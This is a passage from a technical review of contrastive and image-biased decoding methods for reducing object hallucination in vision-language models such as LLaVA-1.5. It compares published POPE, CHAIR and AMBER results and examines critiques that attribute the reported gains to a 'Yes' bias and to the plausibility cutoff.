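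The image-biased branch keeps the photograph, request and text so far unchanged and alters only the attention calculation. In each layer of the language model, softmax turns each token's relevance score into an attention weight. Zhu and colleagues add a constant ε to the scores of all image tokens before the softmax. Their default of ε = 2 multiplies the weight of each image token relative to each text token by e², or about 7.4.

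If the image originally received 10% of the attention in a layer, it would receive 45%. With ε = 1 it would receive 23%, and with ε = 5 it would receive 94%. The constant is the same for every image token, so within a layer it doesn't change the relative attention given to different parts of the image.

### Moving towards the better prediction

Write ℓᵢ(w) for a token's logit in the image-biased branch. The score is

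s(w) = ℓₒ(w) + k · [ℓᵢ(w) − ℓₒ(w)],

where k is the contrast strength after an adjustment that varies from step to step. The term in brackets is the boost that a token receives from the additional attention to the image. Its sign is the opposite of the contrastive adjustment in noised-image subtraction, because here the second branch is supposed to be the better one.

At k = 0 the formula gives the original prediction, and at k = 1 it gives the image-biased one. Between those values it mixes the two. Above 1 it goes beyond the image-biased prediction, which is easier to see after rearranging the terms:

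s(w) = ℓᵢ(w) + (k − 1) · [ℓᵢ(w) − ℓₒ(w)].

This is the formula of Leng and colleagues, except that the image-biased branch replaces the original branch, and the original branch replaces the one given the noised image. The formula therefore subtracts the original branch's prediction, which is now the weaker of the two.

Invented logits for the desk photograph show why going beyond the second branch can help.

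| Next token | Original logit | Image-biased logit | Boost | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard (absent) | 5.0 | 5.1 | +0.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| plant (present) | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.7 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

The image-biased branch still prefers "keyboard", but the boost is larger for "plant". Once k exceeds 1.67, "plant" has the higher score.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the second branch works well enough without contrast. They fine-tuned an image-biased version of LLaVA-1.5 on instruction data and had it write captions alone. With ε = 2, CHAIR-S was 20.25%, compared with 20.61% for the original model. With ε = 5, it rose to 23.45%. The extra attention barely improves the model's output, and too much of it makes the output worse. The method depends on small logit changes in the right direction, which the formula then amplifies.

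### Content words and function words

To check the direction of these changes, Zhu and colleagues used captions that people had written for COCO photographs. At each position in a caption, they tested whether the word the person actually wrote received the largest boost of all the candidate tokens. They used ChatGPT to divide the words into content words, such as most nouns and adjectives, and function words, such as "a", "to" and "and". The version that Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025) published at a conference workshop gives these results:

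| Model | Content words | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 70.2% | 17.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.3% | 19.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.0% | 25.3% |
| Shikra | 76.5% | 23.2% |

The word boosted most by increased attention to the image is usually correct when the next word should be a content word, but rarely when it should be a function word. This is probably because function words depend on grammar and contain little or no visual information. Increasing attention to the image takes attention away from the text that determines them.

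The test doesn't directly show how often the method corrects hallucinations. A human caption is only one of many correct descriptions, so "near" could count as wrong where the person wrote "by". The person's word may also have already been the model's first choice, leaving no error to correct.

The boost was also unreliable when the two branches made nearly the same prediction. Zhu and colleagues measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and multiplied it by 15,000 to get convenient numbers. On LLaVA-1.5, the right token had the largest boost only 8.5% of the time when the scaled divergence was below 0.2, compared with 59.2% between 0.4 and 0.6 and 85.5% above 1.4. The other three models showed the same pattern.

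Zhu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the branches might agree. The original prediction may already rely heavily on the image, or a guess from the text may happen to be right, such as predicting a keyboard on a desk that has one. In either case, the differences between the branches are small and may be mostly noise, which a strong contrast would amplify.

### Scaling the contrast at each step

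Zhu and colleagues therefore use two indicators to decide how strongly to apply the contrast: how much the original and image-biased predictions diverge, and whether the next token is likely to belong to a content word.

For this second task, Zhu and colleagues compare the model's final prediction with the one it would make from its 24th layer. Its predictions for function words usually stop changing by the middle layers, but its predictions for content words keep changing until the end. A list of function words would not be enough, because a token like "on" may be a preposition or the beginning of a longer word like "onion". On COCO captions, the scaled divergence between the two layers was below 0.4 for 88% of function words, and above 1.4 for 74% of content words and 70% of ambiguous fragments like the "on" in "onion".

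The smaller of the two indicators determines the strength:

k = α · min(D_branches, D_layers), with α = 15,000.

The contrast is therefore strong only when the branches disagree and the next token looks like part of a content word. On the scale above, the prediction would move a fifth of the way towards the image-biased branch if both divergences were 0.2, and beyond that branch if both were 1.4.

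These numbers are hard to reconcile with the standard definition of the divergence. If the extra attention changed the probabilities of two words from 60% and 40% to 50% each, the divergence would be about 0.005. After scaling, k could be as high as 76, and the original prediction would hardly matter. The published values may use a different normalisation, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the default α before using it.

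The full method also includes the plausibility cutoff and requires a small amount of training. Zhu and colleagues worried that changing the attention weights would introduce noise, so they trained a short sequence of artificial input vectors on COCO captions to help the image-biased branch adapt. These vectors add only about 70,000 parameters.

### How much does image-biased decoding help?

The table gives CHAIR-S for detailed descriptions of COCO photographs.

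| Model | Greedy | Beam search | Noised image | Image-biased decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 30.0% | 21.4% | 19.7% | 15.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.2% | 23.6% | 23.7% | 21.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.6% | 18.8% | 18.9% | 12.7% |
| Shikra | 22.0% | 20.2% | 19.5% | 13.2% |

The improvement is large on three of the models, even over greedy decoding. However, beam search alone accounts for more than half of the gain on InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5's greedy score of 20.6% is also far below the 49.6% that Huo and colleagues measured, probably because the captions were much shorter. The results therefore can't be compared directly with those for SID or CRoPS.

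Zhu and colleagues also asked GPT-4V to rate descriptions for correctness and detail. On LLaVA-1.5, image-biased decoding scored 6.7 for correctness and 5.5 for detail, compared with 5.9 and 5.2 for beam search. At least by this measure, the method didn't reduce hallucinations by making descriptions less detailed.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time and measured CHAIR-S again.

| Version | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
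|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.0% | 12.7% |
| Without either indicator | 19.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the content-word indicator | 18.3% | 16.5% |
| Without the branch-divergence indicator | 15.7% | 13.6% |
| Without the trained vectors | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| Without the plausibility cutoff | 15.8% | 13.5% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the version without the indicators keeps only a third of the improvement over greedy decoding. Most of that loss comes from removing the content-word indicator. CHAIR doesn't count errors in function words, so the harm must be indirect. For example, a badly chosen "and" or "with" can lead the model to name another object. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the indicator with an ordinary part-of-speech tagger, CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 was 14.5%, better than having no indicator but worse than comparing layers.

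The cutoff matters much less here than it did for noised-image subtraction in Huo and colleagues' tests. The indicators may already weaken the contrast at many steps where it would otherwise promote an implausible token.

The trained vectors lower CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 by 3.1 points. Zhu and colleagues trained them on COCO captions and tested the method on COCO photographs, so some of this reduction could come from learning the style of those captions, which are typically short and name only a few objects. Without the vectors, CHAIR-S was 15.8%, compared with 14.2% for OPERA, another decoding method for reducing hallucination.

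### When the image itself is misleading

We can't expect more attention to the image to correct an error that the image caused. Zhu and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo playing table tennis and asked whether the man was a professional table tennis player. The model answered incorrectly at first, but correctly after they cropped out the racket.

They argue that such errors are rare in the usual tests. They gave GPT-4V 500 of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers on MME, and it attributed only 4% of them to misleading parts of the image. But their prompt used the table tennis case as its example, so GPT-4V may have looked mainly for conflicts between the picture and general knowledge. It could have missed simpler misreadings, such as a towel mistaken for a surfboard. The masking experiment by Li and colleagues used different questions and methods, but it corrected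 nearly a quarter of the errors tested, which suggests that misleading visual evidence causes more than 4% of errors. When the visual evidence is misleading, image-biased decoding could strengthen the hallucination.

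## Do these methods make yes-or-no answers about objects more accurate?

Subtracting the prediction made from a noised image gives more accurate yes-or-no answers than ordinary sampling. Most of that advantage disappears when the baseline is greedy decoding, and on LLaVA-1.5, the model with the most published results, the subtraction usually makes the model say yes to more objects that aren't in the image.

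### The original results

Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP on all 27,000 POPE questions and averaged five runs. Their baseline sampled each answer from the model's full distribution. Visual contrastive decoding raised accuracy in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and setting, by 0.9 to 5.8 points.

Precision and recall show whether the models hallucinated less, which accuracy doesn't. In the random COCO setting, LLaVA-1.5 had a recall of 72.8%, so it recognised 1,092 of the 1,500 present objects. Its precision was 92.1%, so it answered "Yes" about 1,185 times in total, and the other 93 "Yes" answers were about absent objects. The same calculation gives the other counts in this table.

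| Model and COCO setting | Accuracy, sampling | Accuracy, noised image | False "Yes", sampling | False "Yes", noised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 83.3% | 87.7% | 93 | 117 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 79.0% | 80.9% | 223 | 323 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 84.7% | 88.6% | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 82.3% | 84.3% | 121 | 203 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 80.7% | 84.5% | 267 | 154 |
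| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 75.8% | 79.6% | 410 | 304 |

With visual contrastive decoding, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL became more accurate but also hallucinated more. In the random setting, LLaVA-1.5 missed 157 fewer present objects but wrongly answered "Yes" for 24 more absent ones. Only InstructBLIP improved as intended, giving far fewer false "Yes" answers with almost the same recall.

The published InstructBLIP results with subtraction are identical for the 7B and 13B versions, down to the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copying error. If the 7B figures are wrong, the size of the drop is unknown.

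The same three models also had higher average scores on the four hallucination subtasks of MME, which have a maximum total of 800. Standard deviations over five runs are in brackets.

| Model | Sampling | Noised image | Existence subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 565 (33) | 605 (19) | 176 → 185 |
| Qwen-VL | 587 (31) | 597 (12) | 155 → 156 |
| InstructBLIP | 380 (40) | 448 (13) | 141 → 168 |

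InstructBLIP's gain is much larger than the variation between runs, LLaVA-1.5's is less certain, and Qwen-VL's could easily be due to chance. Scores varied less between runs with the subtraction, as they would if the method only made decoding less random. In a separate set of runs without the plausibility cutoff, LLaVA-1.5 scored 577, only 12 points above the sampling baseline.

### Why the baseline matters

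Sampling is a poor way to answer a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 80% on each question in a group, and "Yes" is correct for 80% of them. Greedy decoding always answers "Yes" and gets 80% right. Sampling answers "Yes" 80% of the time whether or not the object is present, so it gets 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% right on average.

The same gap appears in real models. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), greedy decoding has higher accuracy and F1 on POPE than top-p sampling for all four models. For MiniGPT-4, its accuracy is 16.2 points higher.

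Leng and colleagues repeated their random COCO test on LLaVA-1.5 with five decoding rules. Top-k sampling used k = 50 and top-p sampling used p = 0.9. The false "Yes" counts are again calculated from precision and recall.

| Decoding rule | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | False "Yes" without | False "Yes" with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, temperature 1.5 | 79.3% | 87.0% | 163 | 122 |
| Top-k | 83.0% | 87.5% | 97 | 122 |
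| Top-p | 84.9% | 87.8% | 62 | 122 |
| Top-k, temperature 0.7 | 85.2% | 87.9% | 61 | 121 |
| Greedy | 87.1% | 88.5% | 31 | 114 |

The gain shrinks from 7.7 points with the most random decoding rule to 1.4 with greedy decoding. With the subtraction, the model gives 114 to 122 false "Yes" answers under every rule, while the number without it depends heavily on the rule. The subtraction therefore appears to reduce hallucination only when the baseline is very random.

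With greedy decoding, the model said yes to 124 more objects labelled as present, but also to 82 more labelled as absent. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of POPE's "Yes" labels were wrong (about 140 of 1,500), so some of those 124 objects may not be in the pictures.

*Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) reports a similar comparison for noised images and disturbed instructions. In the random setting, both methods do clearly better than sampling but slightly worse than greedy decoding.

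### A shift towards "Yes"

The best-known critique of these methods comes from Yin, Si and Wang, in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (NeurIPS 2025). They argue that the gains on POPE have two causes unrelated to hallucination: a general shift towards "Yes", and the plausibility cutoff, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding.

The formula shows how such a shift can arise. Let M₀ be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" in the original branch, and Mᵣ the same difference in the reference branch. Without subtraction, greedy decoding answers "Yes" when M₀ is above zero. With it, the answer is "Yes" when

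M₀ > [α / (1 + α)] · Mᵣ.

At α = 1, the subtraction moves the threshold for answering "Yes" from zero to half the reference margin. If the noised image gives Mᵣ = −2, the threshold becomes −1, and an answer with M₀ = −0.8 changes from "No" to "Yes". If Mᵣ were −2 for every question, the method would only make the model more likely to say "Yes". To separate present objects from absent ones better than M₀ alone does, the method needs Mᵣ to be generally lower for present objects than for absent ones with similar M₀.

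Yin and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on each kind of image, using greedy decoding. The table shows their two main examples, with false "Yes" counts calculated from the accuracies and Yes rates.

| Dataset and input | Accuracy | Yes rate | False "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, clear image | 87.1% | 39.2% | 31 |
| COCO random, noised image alone | 76.7% | 28.2% | 23 |
| COCO random, noised image subtracted | 88.6% | 46.4% | 117 |
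| GQA adversarial, clear image | 80.9% | 54.0% | 347 |
| GQA adversarial, noised image alone | 71.5% | 41.3% | 297 |
| GQA adversarial, noised image subtracted | 78.0% | 63.3% | 530 |

The model answered "Yes" about absent objects less often with noised images than with clear ones, although the noise was meant to bring out hallucinations. With noised images it mostly missed objects that were there and answered "No", so subtracting these predictions pushed the answers towards "Yes". That raised accuracy on the COCO questions, where the model had been missing many objects, and lowered it on the GQA questions, where it already answered "Yes" too often.

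One of their examples shows why noise can have this effect. The model wrongly answered four when asked how many uncut fruits were in a picture. As the noise increased, its answer fell to three, two and then zero, because less of the picture was visible. The subtraction left the original answer of four unchanged.

Noised-image subtraction also scored 0.7 to 3.3 points below greedy decoding on A-OKVQA and GQA, in all 12 comparisons across the three settings and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Leng and colleagues had compared the method with sampling instead, and found gains for the 7B model in the same six combinations of dataset and setting.

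Accuracy does not always improve when the Yes rate moves closer to 50%, although Yin and colleagues describe it as doing so. On the random A-OKVQA questions, the 7B model's Yes rate rose from 45.1% to 52.0%, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.8%. The subtraction must have turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, found a larger shift in a copy of LLaVA-1.5 compressed to 4 bits per weight. Shown only the noised image, the model answered "Yes" to 0.3% of COCO questions. Subtracting the predictions made from that image raised the model's "Yes" rate from 42.1% to 57.8% and lowered its accuracy from 85.9% to 83.2%. These figures imply that the share of questions about absent objects it answered "Yes" to rose from about 6% to 25%.

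The direction of the shift depends on the reference. Saha and colleagues also replaced the image tokens of the uncompressed model in several ways:

- With a uniform gray image, it never answered "Yes".
- With tokens from a different image, it answered "Yes" to 27.8% of questions.
- With all image tokens set to zero, it always answered "Yes".

None of these inputs contains information about the real picture. Subtracting the gray-image prediction would push answers towards "Yes", while subtracting the zero-token prediction would push them towards "No".

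Even noise doesn't always push answers towards "Yes". In the greedy tests by Huo and colleagues, the subtraction lowered accuracy on random questions and raised it on adversarial ones, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found on COCO. Before the subtraction, Huo and colleagues' version of LLaVA-1.5 was 9.5 points less accurate on adversarial questions than on random ones. Both settings use the same present objects, so this gap corresponds to about 285 extra false "Yes" answers in the adversarial setting. The subtraction reduced that number to about 207. A shift towards "No" would produce this pattern, and differences in the prompt or the code may explain why the two studies found shifts in opposite directions.

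### Two sham methods

If a shift towards "Yes" is enough to raise POPE scores, a method that does nothing else should work too. Yin and colleagues built two such methods, neither of which uses a reference branch:

- **A changed prompt.** They added "Answer Yes if possible" to the user's question.
- **A changed rule for close calls.** Whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" differed by less than a set amount, they changed the answer to "Yes".

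These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO with greedy decoding:

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy alone | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| Noised image | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| SID | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Changed prompt | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Changed rule | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

The changed rule beat noised-image subtraction in all nine combinations of setting and model. The models included LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL as well as the 7B model. The rule also led to fewer hallucinations. On the random questions, the 7B model gave about 69 false "Yes" answers with the rule and 117 with the subtraction, though it recognised slightly fewer of the objects that were present (83.8% against 85.0%).

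The rule works because, for many of the model's wrong "No" answers, "Yes" was nearly as probable. But it can also overcorrect. On the adversarial questions from GQA, it lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%, a larger drop than the subtraction caused.

These results show that POPE accuracy can't establish whether a model perceives the image better or is just more likely to answer "Yes". They don't prove that the subtraction works the same way as the sham methods, since two methods can reach similar scores by changing different answers. Yin and colleagues also didn't test InstructBLIP, the one model for which Leng and colleagues' figures show fewer false "Yes" answers.

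The shift matters especially for models that rarely say "Yes". *SDCD* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, had a baseline precision of 98.4% and a recall of 64.5% on the random COCO questions, which means it said "Yes" to only about 16 absent objects but missed about 532 present ones. Removing every hallucination would raise its accuracy by half a percentage point, so any larger gain has to come from recognising more objects.

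### How much does the cutoff explain?

Yin and colleagues tested the other part of their argument by sampling answers with the plausibility cutoff but no subtraction. For the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?", LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned a probability of 8.8% to "Yes" and 91.2% to "No". "Yes" is less than a tenth as likely as "No", so the cutoff removes it and sampling cannot produce the wrong answer.

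On GQA, the cutoff alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models and three settings. (The paper's text gives the gain as about 2.5%, which doesn't match its results.) Adding noised-image subtraction to the cutoff raised accuracy further in all nine comparisons, though by only 0.1 points in three of them.

Its advantage was larger on some COCO questions. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

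| Dataset and setting | Sampling | Cutoff alone | Noised image with cutoff | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.6% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 87.1% |
| COCO, popular | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| COCO, adversarial | 80.2% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| A-OKVQA, random | 84.6% | 86.5% | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 74.8% | 76.1% | 74.8% | 78.8% |

The subtraction beat the cutoff alone in 17 of the 21 published comparisons, so the claim that the cutoff accounts for nearly all the gains is too strong. On the random COCO questions, the cutoff accounts for less than half of the gain.

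The cutoff also doesn't turn sampling into greedy decoding at the default β = 0.1. If "Yes" had a probability of 10% instead of 8.8%, it would pass the cutoff, and sampling would still choose it one time in ten. In the table, the cutoff recovers at most about half of the difference between sampling and greedy decoding.

The extra gain from the subtraction could come from sharpening rather than from the noised image, because the formula sharpens the distribution whatever the reference contains. Sampling at half the normal temperature with the same cutoff would separate the two effects, but Yin and colleagues' comparison doesn't include that control.

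Their figures for instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) may be unreliable. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the accuracy, F1 and Yes rate with ICD match those with the cutoff alone to the last published digit in all six settings from COCO and A-OKVQA. Even an uninformative reference should have changed some sampled answers, so the contrast may not have been active in those runs.

### Adding one constant to every answer

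Bendre and colleagues tested the shift more directly. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 COCO questions with greedy decoding, then added the same constant to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits on every question. The constant doesn't depend on the image, so it can only move the threshold for answering "Yes".

The best constant was +0.84, which raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%. No contrastive method reached that score.

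| Method | Accuracy | Yes rate | Accuracy with the method's average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy alone | 85.5% | 41.2% | not applicable |
| Noised image | 85.0% | 48.2% | 86.5% |
| ICD | 85.0% | 40.0% | 84.9% |
| SID | 85.9% | 44.3% | 86.4% |

Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant using the correct answers to the same questions, which gives it an advantage. For the last column, they avoided this by applying each method's average shift in the logit difference to every question. For noised images, this was 1.4 points more accurate than the method itself, so varying the shift from question to question made the answers worse.

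The variation also made SID's answers slightly worse, but it raised ICD's accuracy by 0.11 percentage points, or about ten answers out of 9,000. ICD made the model slightly more likely to answer "No". The figures imply that it reduced false "Yes" answers from about 260 to 223 but also lost about 75 correct "Yes" answers. Subtracting predictions made from a noised image raised false "Yes" answers from 257 to about 590.

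This test covers one model and one dataset, and a constant would have to suit both the model and the dataset it is used on. The best value for COCO could lower accuracy on GQA, where the same model already answers "Yes" more often. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also identifies biased Yes rates as a problem, particularly on A-OKVQA and GQA, and proposes a decoding method that doesn't use a contrast.

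### Do some references separate present from absent objects?

A method that improves a model's judgement should make it answer "Yes" more often when an object is present and less often when it is absent. In CONCOR, Chen and colleagues reported these two rates separately for LLaVA-1.5-7B, using ordinary sampling and COCO questions, 4,500 about present objects and 4,500 about absent ones.

| Method | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Accuracy |
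|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| Noised image | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

Noise and SID raised both rates, and ICD lowered both. Only AvisC, whose reference keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention, improved both. Chen and colleagues regard this as genuine suppression of hallucinations and point out that SID would rank above AvisC on accuracy alone.

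However, less random sampling has the same effect, because random choices produce both missed objects and false "Yes" answers. In tests by Bendre and colleagues, the same model with plain greedy decoding said "Yes" to 76.7% of present objects and 5.7% of absent ones, both better than AvisC's rates. The two groups may have used different prompts or code, but the comparison means AvisC's result with sampling isn't enough to show that its reference helps.

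### An image-free reference against greedy decoding

Leng and colleagues don't appear to have published a rebuttal to the critique. Later researchers have mostly accepted its concerns and used stricter comparisons. The closest thing to a partial defence is Shin's comparison of noised and missing images with greedy decoding on the same questions.

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 83.58% of 2,400 adversarial questions correctly with greedy decoding alone. Subtracting the image-free prediction raised this to 84.50%, or 22 more correct answers. Subtracting the noised-image prediction lowered it to 80.71%, or 69 fewer correct answers than greedy decoding alone. A test comparing the answers that changed from wrong to right with those that changed from right to wrong gave p = 0.004 for the improvement, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

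A fixed shift is also a less obvious explanation here than for the gains on random questions, because the two sham methods of Yin and colleagues gained at most 0.1 points in the adversarial setting on this model. But both methods push only towards "Yes", and their settings may not have been the best for these questions. Applying the constant-shift test of Bendre and colleagues to the image-free reference would give a clearer answer.

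Shin also tested LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-NeXT. Across the three models and three POPE settings, the image-free reference never scored below greedy decoding, and it scored statistically significantly higher in four of the nine combinations after correction for multiple tests. Which setting benefited varied by model, so one model's gain in a setting doesn't predict where another model will improve.

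## Do they remove invented objects from free-form descriptions?

The original evidence on free-form descriptions is favourable but very small. Leng and colleagues had three models describe images from LLaVA-Bench, once with ordinary sampling and once with predictions from a noised image subtracted. OpenAI's GPT-4V then checked both descriptions against the image and rated each from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for detail.

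| Model | Accuracy, sampling | Accuracy, noised image | Detail, sampling | Detail, noised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3.23 | 4.15 | 3.54 | 3.85 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.84 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.69 |
| Qwen-VL | 4.76 | 6.69 | 3.46 | 4.46 |

The ratings for accuracy and detail both rose for every model, so the method didn't gain accuracy by making the descriptions vaguer. But LLaVA-Bench has only 24 images, and the ratings seem to cover only 13 descriptions per model, because all twelve averages are multiples of one thirteenth, allowing for rounding. If so, LLaVA-1.5's gain in detail totals four points across 13 descriptions. Leng and colleagues give no standard deviations. Their published example of the grading prompt puts the description from contrastive decoding first. If they always used that order, GPT-4V may have favoured the first description, despite instructions not to.

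As in their POPE tests, the baseline was ordinary sampling. Later studies added greedy decoding and found much less benefit.

### Comparisons with greedy decoding

Yin and colleagues tested two subtraction methods with both decoding rules. One subtracts predictions made from a noised image, and the other, SID, subtracts predictions made with only the least attended image tokens kept. They also tested sampling with the plausibility cutoff but no subtraction. Lower CHAIR scores and higher LLaVA-Bench scores are better.

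| Decoding | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.6% | 7.2% | 65.7 |
| Greedy, noised image | 25.4% | 8.1% | 64.6 |
| Greedy, SID | 24.9% | 7.5% | 64.9 |
| Sampling | 23.2% | 7.7% | 64.3 |
| Sampling, cutoff alone | 22.4% | 7.4% | 65.3 |
| Sampling, noised image | 25.8% | 8.3% | 64.2 |
| Sampling, SID | 25.2% | 7.9% | 64.5 |

Both methods increased the share of captions with a hallucinated object, regardless of the decoding rule. The LLaVA-Bench scores differ by at most 1.5 points, which is too small a difference to be very informative on a 60-question test.

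Bendre and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 500 COCO photographs, with two newer models as well as LLaVA-1.5. These are the CHAIR-S scores:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Noised image, β = 0.1 | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Noised image, β = 0.2 | 56.2% | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| SID, β = 0.1 | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
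| SID, β = 0.2 | 51.5% | 27.8% | 33.0% |
| Cutoff alone, β = 0.1 | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the best CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I scores on all three models. Noised-image subtraction improved little on sampling, except on Qwen2.5-VL. Since the method already includes the cutoff, the fairest comparison is with the cutoff alone. Compared with that, subtracting the noised-image prediction made CHAIR-S worse by 3.8 to 5.3 points. With 500 captions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so no single gap is conclusive, but subtraction did worse on all three models.

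SID is a partial exception. It scored 1.6 points better than the cutoff alone on LLaVA-1.5 but clearly worse on the two newer models.

Bendre and colleagues sampled all their contrastive captions, so their results don't show how the subtraction affects greedy captions. Shin tested this on 500 captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that subtracting predictions made from a noised or missing image didn't reduce CHAIR hallucination compared with greedy decoding alone. Subtracting the image-free prediction significantly increased CHAIR-I, although it had improved the same model's answers to adversarial POPE questions.

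*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) compared captions of 400 images at maximum lengths of 64, 80 and 128 tokens. At all three lengths, noised-image subtraction raised CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, above the baseline.

The results for InstructBLIP are better. In the tests by Huo and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, its CHAIR-S was about ten points lower with a noised reference than with greedy decoding. InstructBLIP was also the model that gave fewer false "Yes" answers in the original POPE results. None of the critical caption studies above includes results for it, so the subtraction may still work on some models and not on others.

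### What the cutoff does to a sampled caption

The cutoff can reduce hallucinations because sampling without it gives every token some chance of appearing. Suppose the tokens it would remove have a combined probability of 1% at each step. Without the cutoff, a 100-token caption would have a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. The model then continues from text that includes the odd token, which may lead it to name further objects that aren't there.

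The cutoff doesn't remove likely hallucinations. In the plate of broccoli example, where "carrot" is the most likely token at 51%, β = 0.1 removes only tokens with a probability below 5.1%. All three cutlery words remain, including "knife" at 7%.

Bendre and colleagues argue that the cutoff turns sampling into something close to greedy decoding. To test this, they generated three answers to each of the 60 LLaVA-Bench questions: one with greedy decoding, one with plain sampling and one with sampling plus the cutoff. They then measured how much of their vocabulary two answers share:

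J = number of distinct tokens in both answers ÷ number of distinct tokens in either answer.

If each word is one token, "a dog on a beach" and "a dog on the sand" share three of six distinct tokens, so J = 0.5. Identical vocabularies give 1. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Cutoff β | Similarity to greedy answer | Similarity to sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cutoff) | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
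| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

As β rises, the answers become more like the greedy ones, while their similarity to plain sampling barely changes. The same happened on the other two models. At β = 1 only the most likely token should remain, and near-ties between tokens probably explain why the similarity to the greedy answers isn't exactly 1.

At the default β of 0.1, however, the similarity rose by only about a tenth of the difference between its values at β = 0 and β = 1, and the confidence intervals for 0 and 0.1 overlap. Even without a cutoff, sampled answers were more like the greedy answer than like each other.

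The effect on CHAIR-S was much larger. The cutoff alone closed 54% of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, 92% on Qwen2.5-VL and 93% on InternVL3. It seems to prevent many of the errors that sampling adds, while the wording still differs considerably from a greedy caption. This would happen if many of those errors begin with very unlikely tokens.

The benefit was less consistent for overall answer quality. On LLaVA-Bench, the cutoff alone raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 73.9 to 80.6, while greedy decoding raised it to 83.6. LLaVA-1.5 gained only 0.6 points from the cutoff and 6.0 from greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues give no LLaVA-Bench scores for the contrastive methods, so these scores show only the effect of the decoding rule.

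### Results on AMBER

In CONCOR, Chen and colleagues tested four contrastive methods with and without the cutoff on AMBER, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and sampled descriptions of up to 256 tokens. All four produced fewer hallucinations with the cutoff. The test didn't include the cutoff without subtraction, so we can't tell from it how much the cutoff would help alone. The cutoff may help here partly by blocking implausible tokens that the subtraction promotes, like "kite" in the beach example.

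Their full AMBER results are more favourable to some references than the COCO results are. AMBER's CHAIR score corresponds to CHAIR-I.

| Method | CHAIR | Descriptions with a hallucination | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.6% | 46.4% | 50.7% |
| Noised image | 10.5% | 46.4% | 51.5% |
| ICD | 8.9% | 40.2% | 51.5% |
| SID | 8.0% | 39.0% | 52.2% |
| AvisC | 10.7% | 48.0% | 52.3% |

SID and ICD, which subtracts the prediction made with a disturbed instruction, both reduced hallucination and mentioned slightly more of the objects present. Distorting the image with noise had almost no effect. In the same group's tests, only AvisC improved both kinds of POPE answer, but its descriptions were slightly worse than the baseline's.

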